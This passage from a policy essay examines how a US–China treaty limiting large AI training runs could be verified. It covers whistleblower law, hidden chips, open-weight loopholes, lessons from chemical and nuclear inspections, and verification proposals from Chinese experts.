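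Staff who reported violations to foreign inspectors would face serious legal risks. China's Counter-Espionage Law, revised in 2023, covers state secrets and other documents and data related to national security, and officials have discussed treating leaks of model technology as a national security offence. A DeepSeek engineer who told an American inspector about an undeclared training run could go to prison, even if the treaty included protections for whistleblowers. Beijing would have to change its law to protect such reports, and employees would have to believe that the protection would last.

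Counting past training cannot close the loophole that public weights create. A developer could download Kimi K3 and train it further using far less than 10²⁶ FLOP. MIRI's draft limits such additional training to 10²³ FLOP, which 1,000 chips could complete in about three days. Inspectors would struggle to detect a training run that small anywhere. They could require developers to count the original training as well, but would still have to find out which model each developer had started from.

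### What is harder in the United States

America has more computing power than China, and so more room to hide a training run. If it had seven times as many chips as the 1.12 million attributed to China, a register that missed 1% of them would leave out about 78,000. A run on those chips could reach the threshold in 37 days. Chinese officials would therefore have at least as much reason to doubt an American register as Americans would have to doubt a Chinese one. Scher and colleagues expect each government to assume that the other is hiding chips.

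American developers also have more secret weights to protect, and would be reluctant to let inspectors sent by Beijing near the machines that hold them. Some of these companies work for the Pentagon, so records of when their chips were in use might reveal military activity.

Whistleblowing would be dangerous in the United States too, because passing trade secrets to a foreign government is a crime there. An OpenAI employee who spoke to a Chinese inspector would need an explicit exemption from that law.

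The US government also lacks an agency that could make companies comply. This is part of a gap between expertise and authority that Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* describes in both the American and Chinese governments. An executive order of June 2026 encourages developers to give the government up to 30 days' access to models before release, but they may refuse. The order also classifies the government's main cyber benchmark, so American officials could not readily share it with China as a common test.

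### Nuclear and chemical inspections

Both countries have admitted foreign inspectors under the Chemical Weapons Convention, which regularly sends them to declared chemical plants, including commercial ones. This is a useful precedent for AI because the same plant can make legal and illegal products, and its owner has trade secrets to protect.

The treaty also lets a member demand a short-notice inspection of a suspicious site, but no member did so in the treaty's first 25 years. The American law that implements the treaty lets the president refuse an inspection on national security grounds. A similar exception in an AI agreement would probably cover the data centres that worried China most.

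Nuclear history shows that verification depends heavily on politics. In 1963 the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year to check a ban on nuclear tests, and the United States wanted seven. Daley (2026) points out in *Proving the Negative* that neither number came from a technical expert. Both reflected how much doubt a government was willing to accept. The treaty they signed that year did not cover underground tests, the ones that would have required inspections.

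Daley considers almost the same AI agreement as this one and expects a vicious circle. Governments would restrict inspectors for fear of spying, the restrictions would leave more doubt about cheating, and domestic opponents would use that doubt to demand still more access. Better analysis could make the problem worse, because software that can detect a forbidden run from power data can also reveal a rival's research schedule.

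The comparison with nuclear weapons fails in several ways. Making bomb material takes special equipment and leaves physical traces, while AI chips also do ordinary commercial work and model weights can be copied in hours. The computing power needed to reach a given AI capability falls to a third every year, whereas the amount of uranium needed for a bomb is roughly fixed. An inspector who finds a hidden missile can demand its destruction, but finding a hidden training run after it ends may achieve little. Cold War agreements also rested partly on both sides accepting rough equality. A government that thinks a lead in AI could become permanent has much less reason to give advance warning of its progress.

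### What Chinese experts propose

*Safety of AI needs proof, not promises* (2026), by Dong Ting of Tsinghua University, makes the most direct Chinese case for verification. Dong argues that cooperation should come before trust, contrary to the usual advice, because Cold War inspections worked without trust. Dong wants outside testers to check for dangerous abilities before release, and systems to keep records of their actions that nobody can secretly alter. Developers could use cryptography to prove some facts to outsiders without revealing a model's weights or data.

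This is close to what Baker and colleagues recommend, though Dong says little about data centres or hidden chips. Dong also thinks American safety standards have become a way to protect American companies, so China would want to help design the tests. Dong accepts that disputes over the limits and the test data would continue, and that one certificate would not be enough for models that change quickly.

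In *How China and the U.S. Can Expand Artificial Intelligence Cooperation*, Sun Chenghao expects mutual openness about nuclear weapons and other strategic capabilities to be difficult in the near term, because the two countries lack trust and verification is hard. Another publication from the same Tsinghua centre, CISS, reports that Chinese and American experts have continued unofficial talks on loss of control, cyberattacks and biological risks.

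Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, who worked with staff of Chinese AI companies, also call for countries to coordinate verification so that outsiders can check and compare safety commitments over time. Their report does not cover military AI, where some of the worst disputes over access would arise. These experts do not speak for the Chinese government, and none of their proposals would send American inspectors into a Chinese data centre.

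Scientists could test some of the methods before governments agreed to anything. Daley cites an international group that spent two decades developing ways to detect nuclear explosions, and much of its work later went into the test-ban treaty. Dong proposes joint work by researchers in China, the United States, Europe and Singapore. They could begin by re-running part of the training of a small open-weight model. Its weights would already be public, so the developer would have to share only the code, the data and some copies of the model saved during training.
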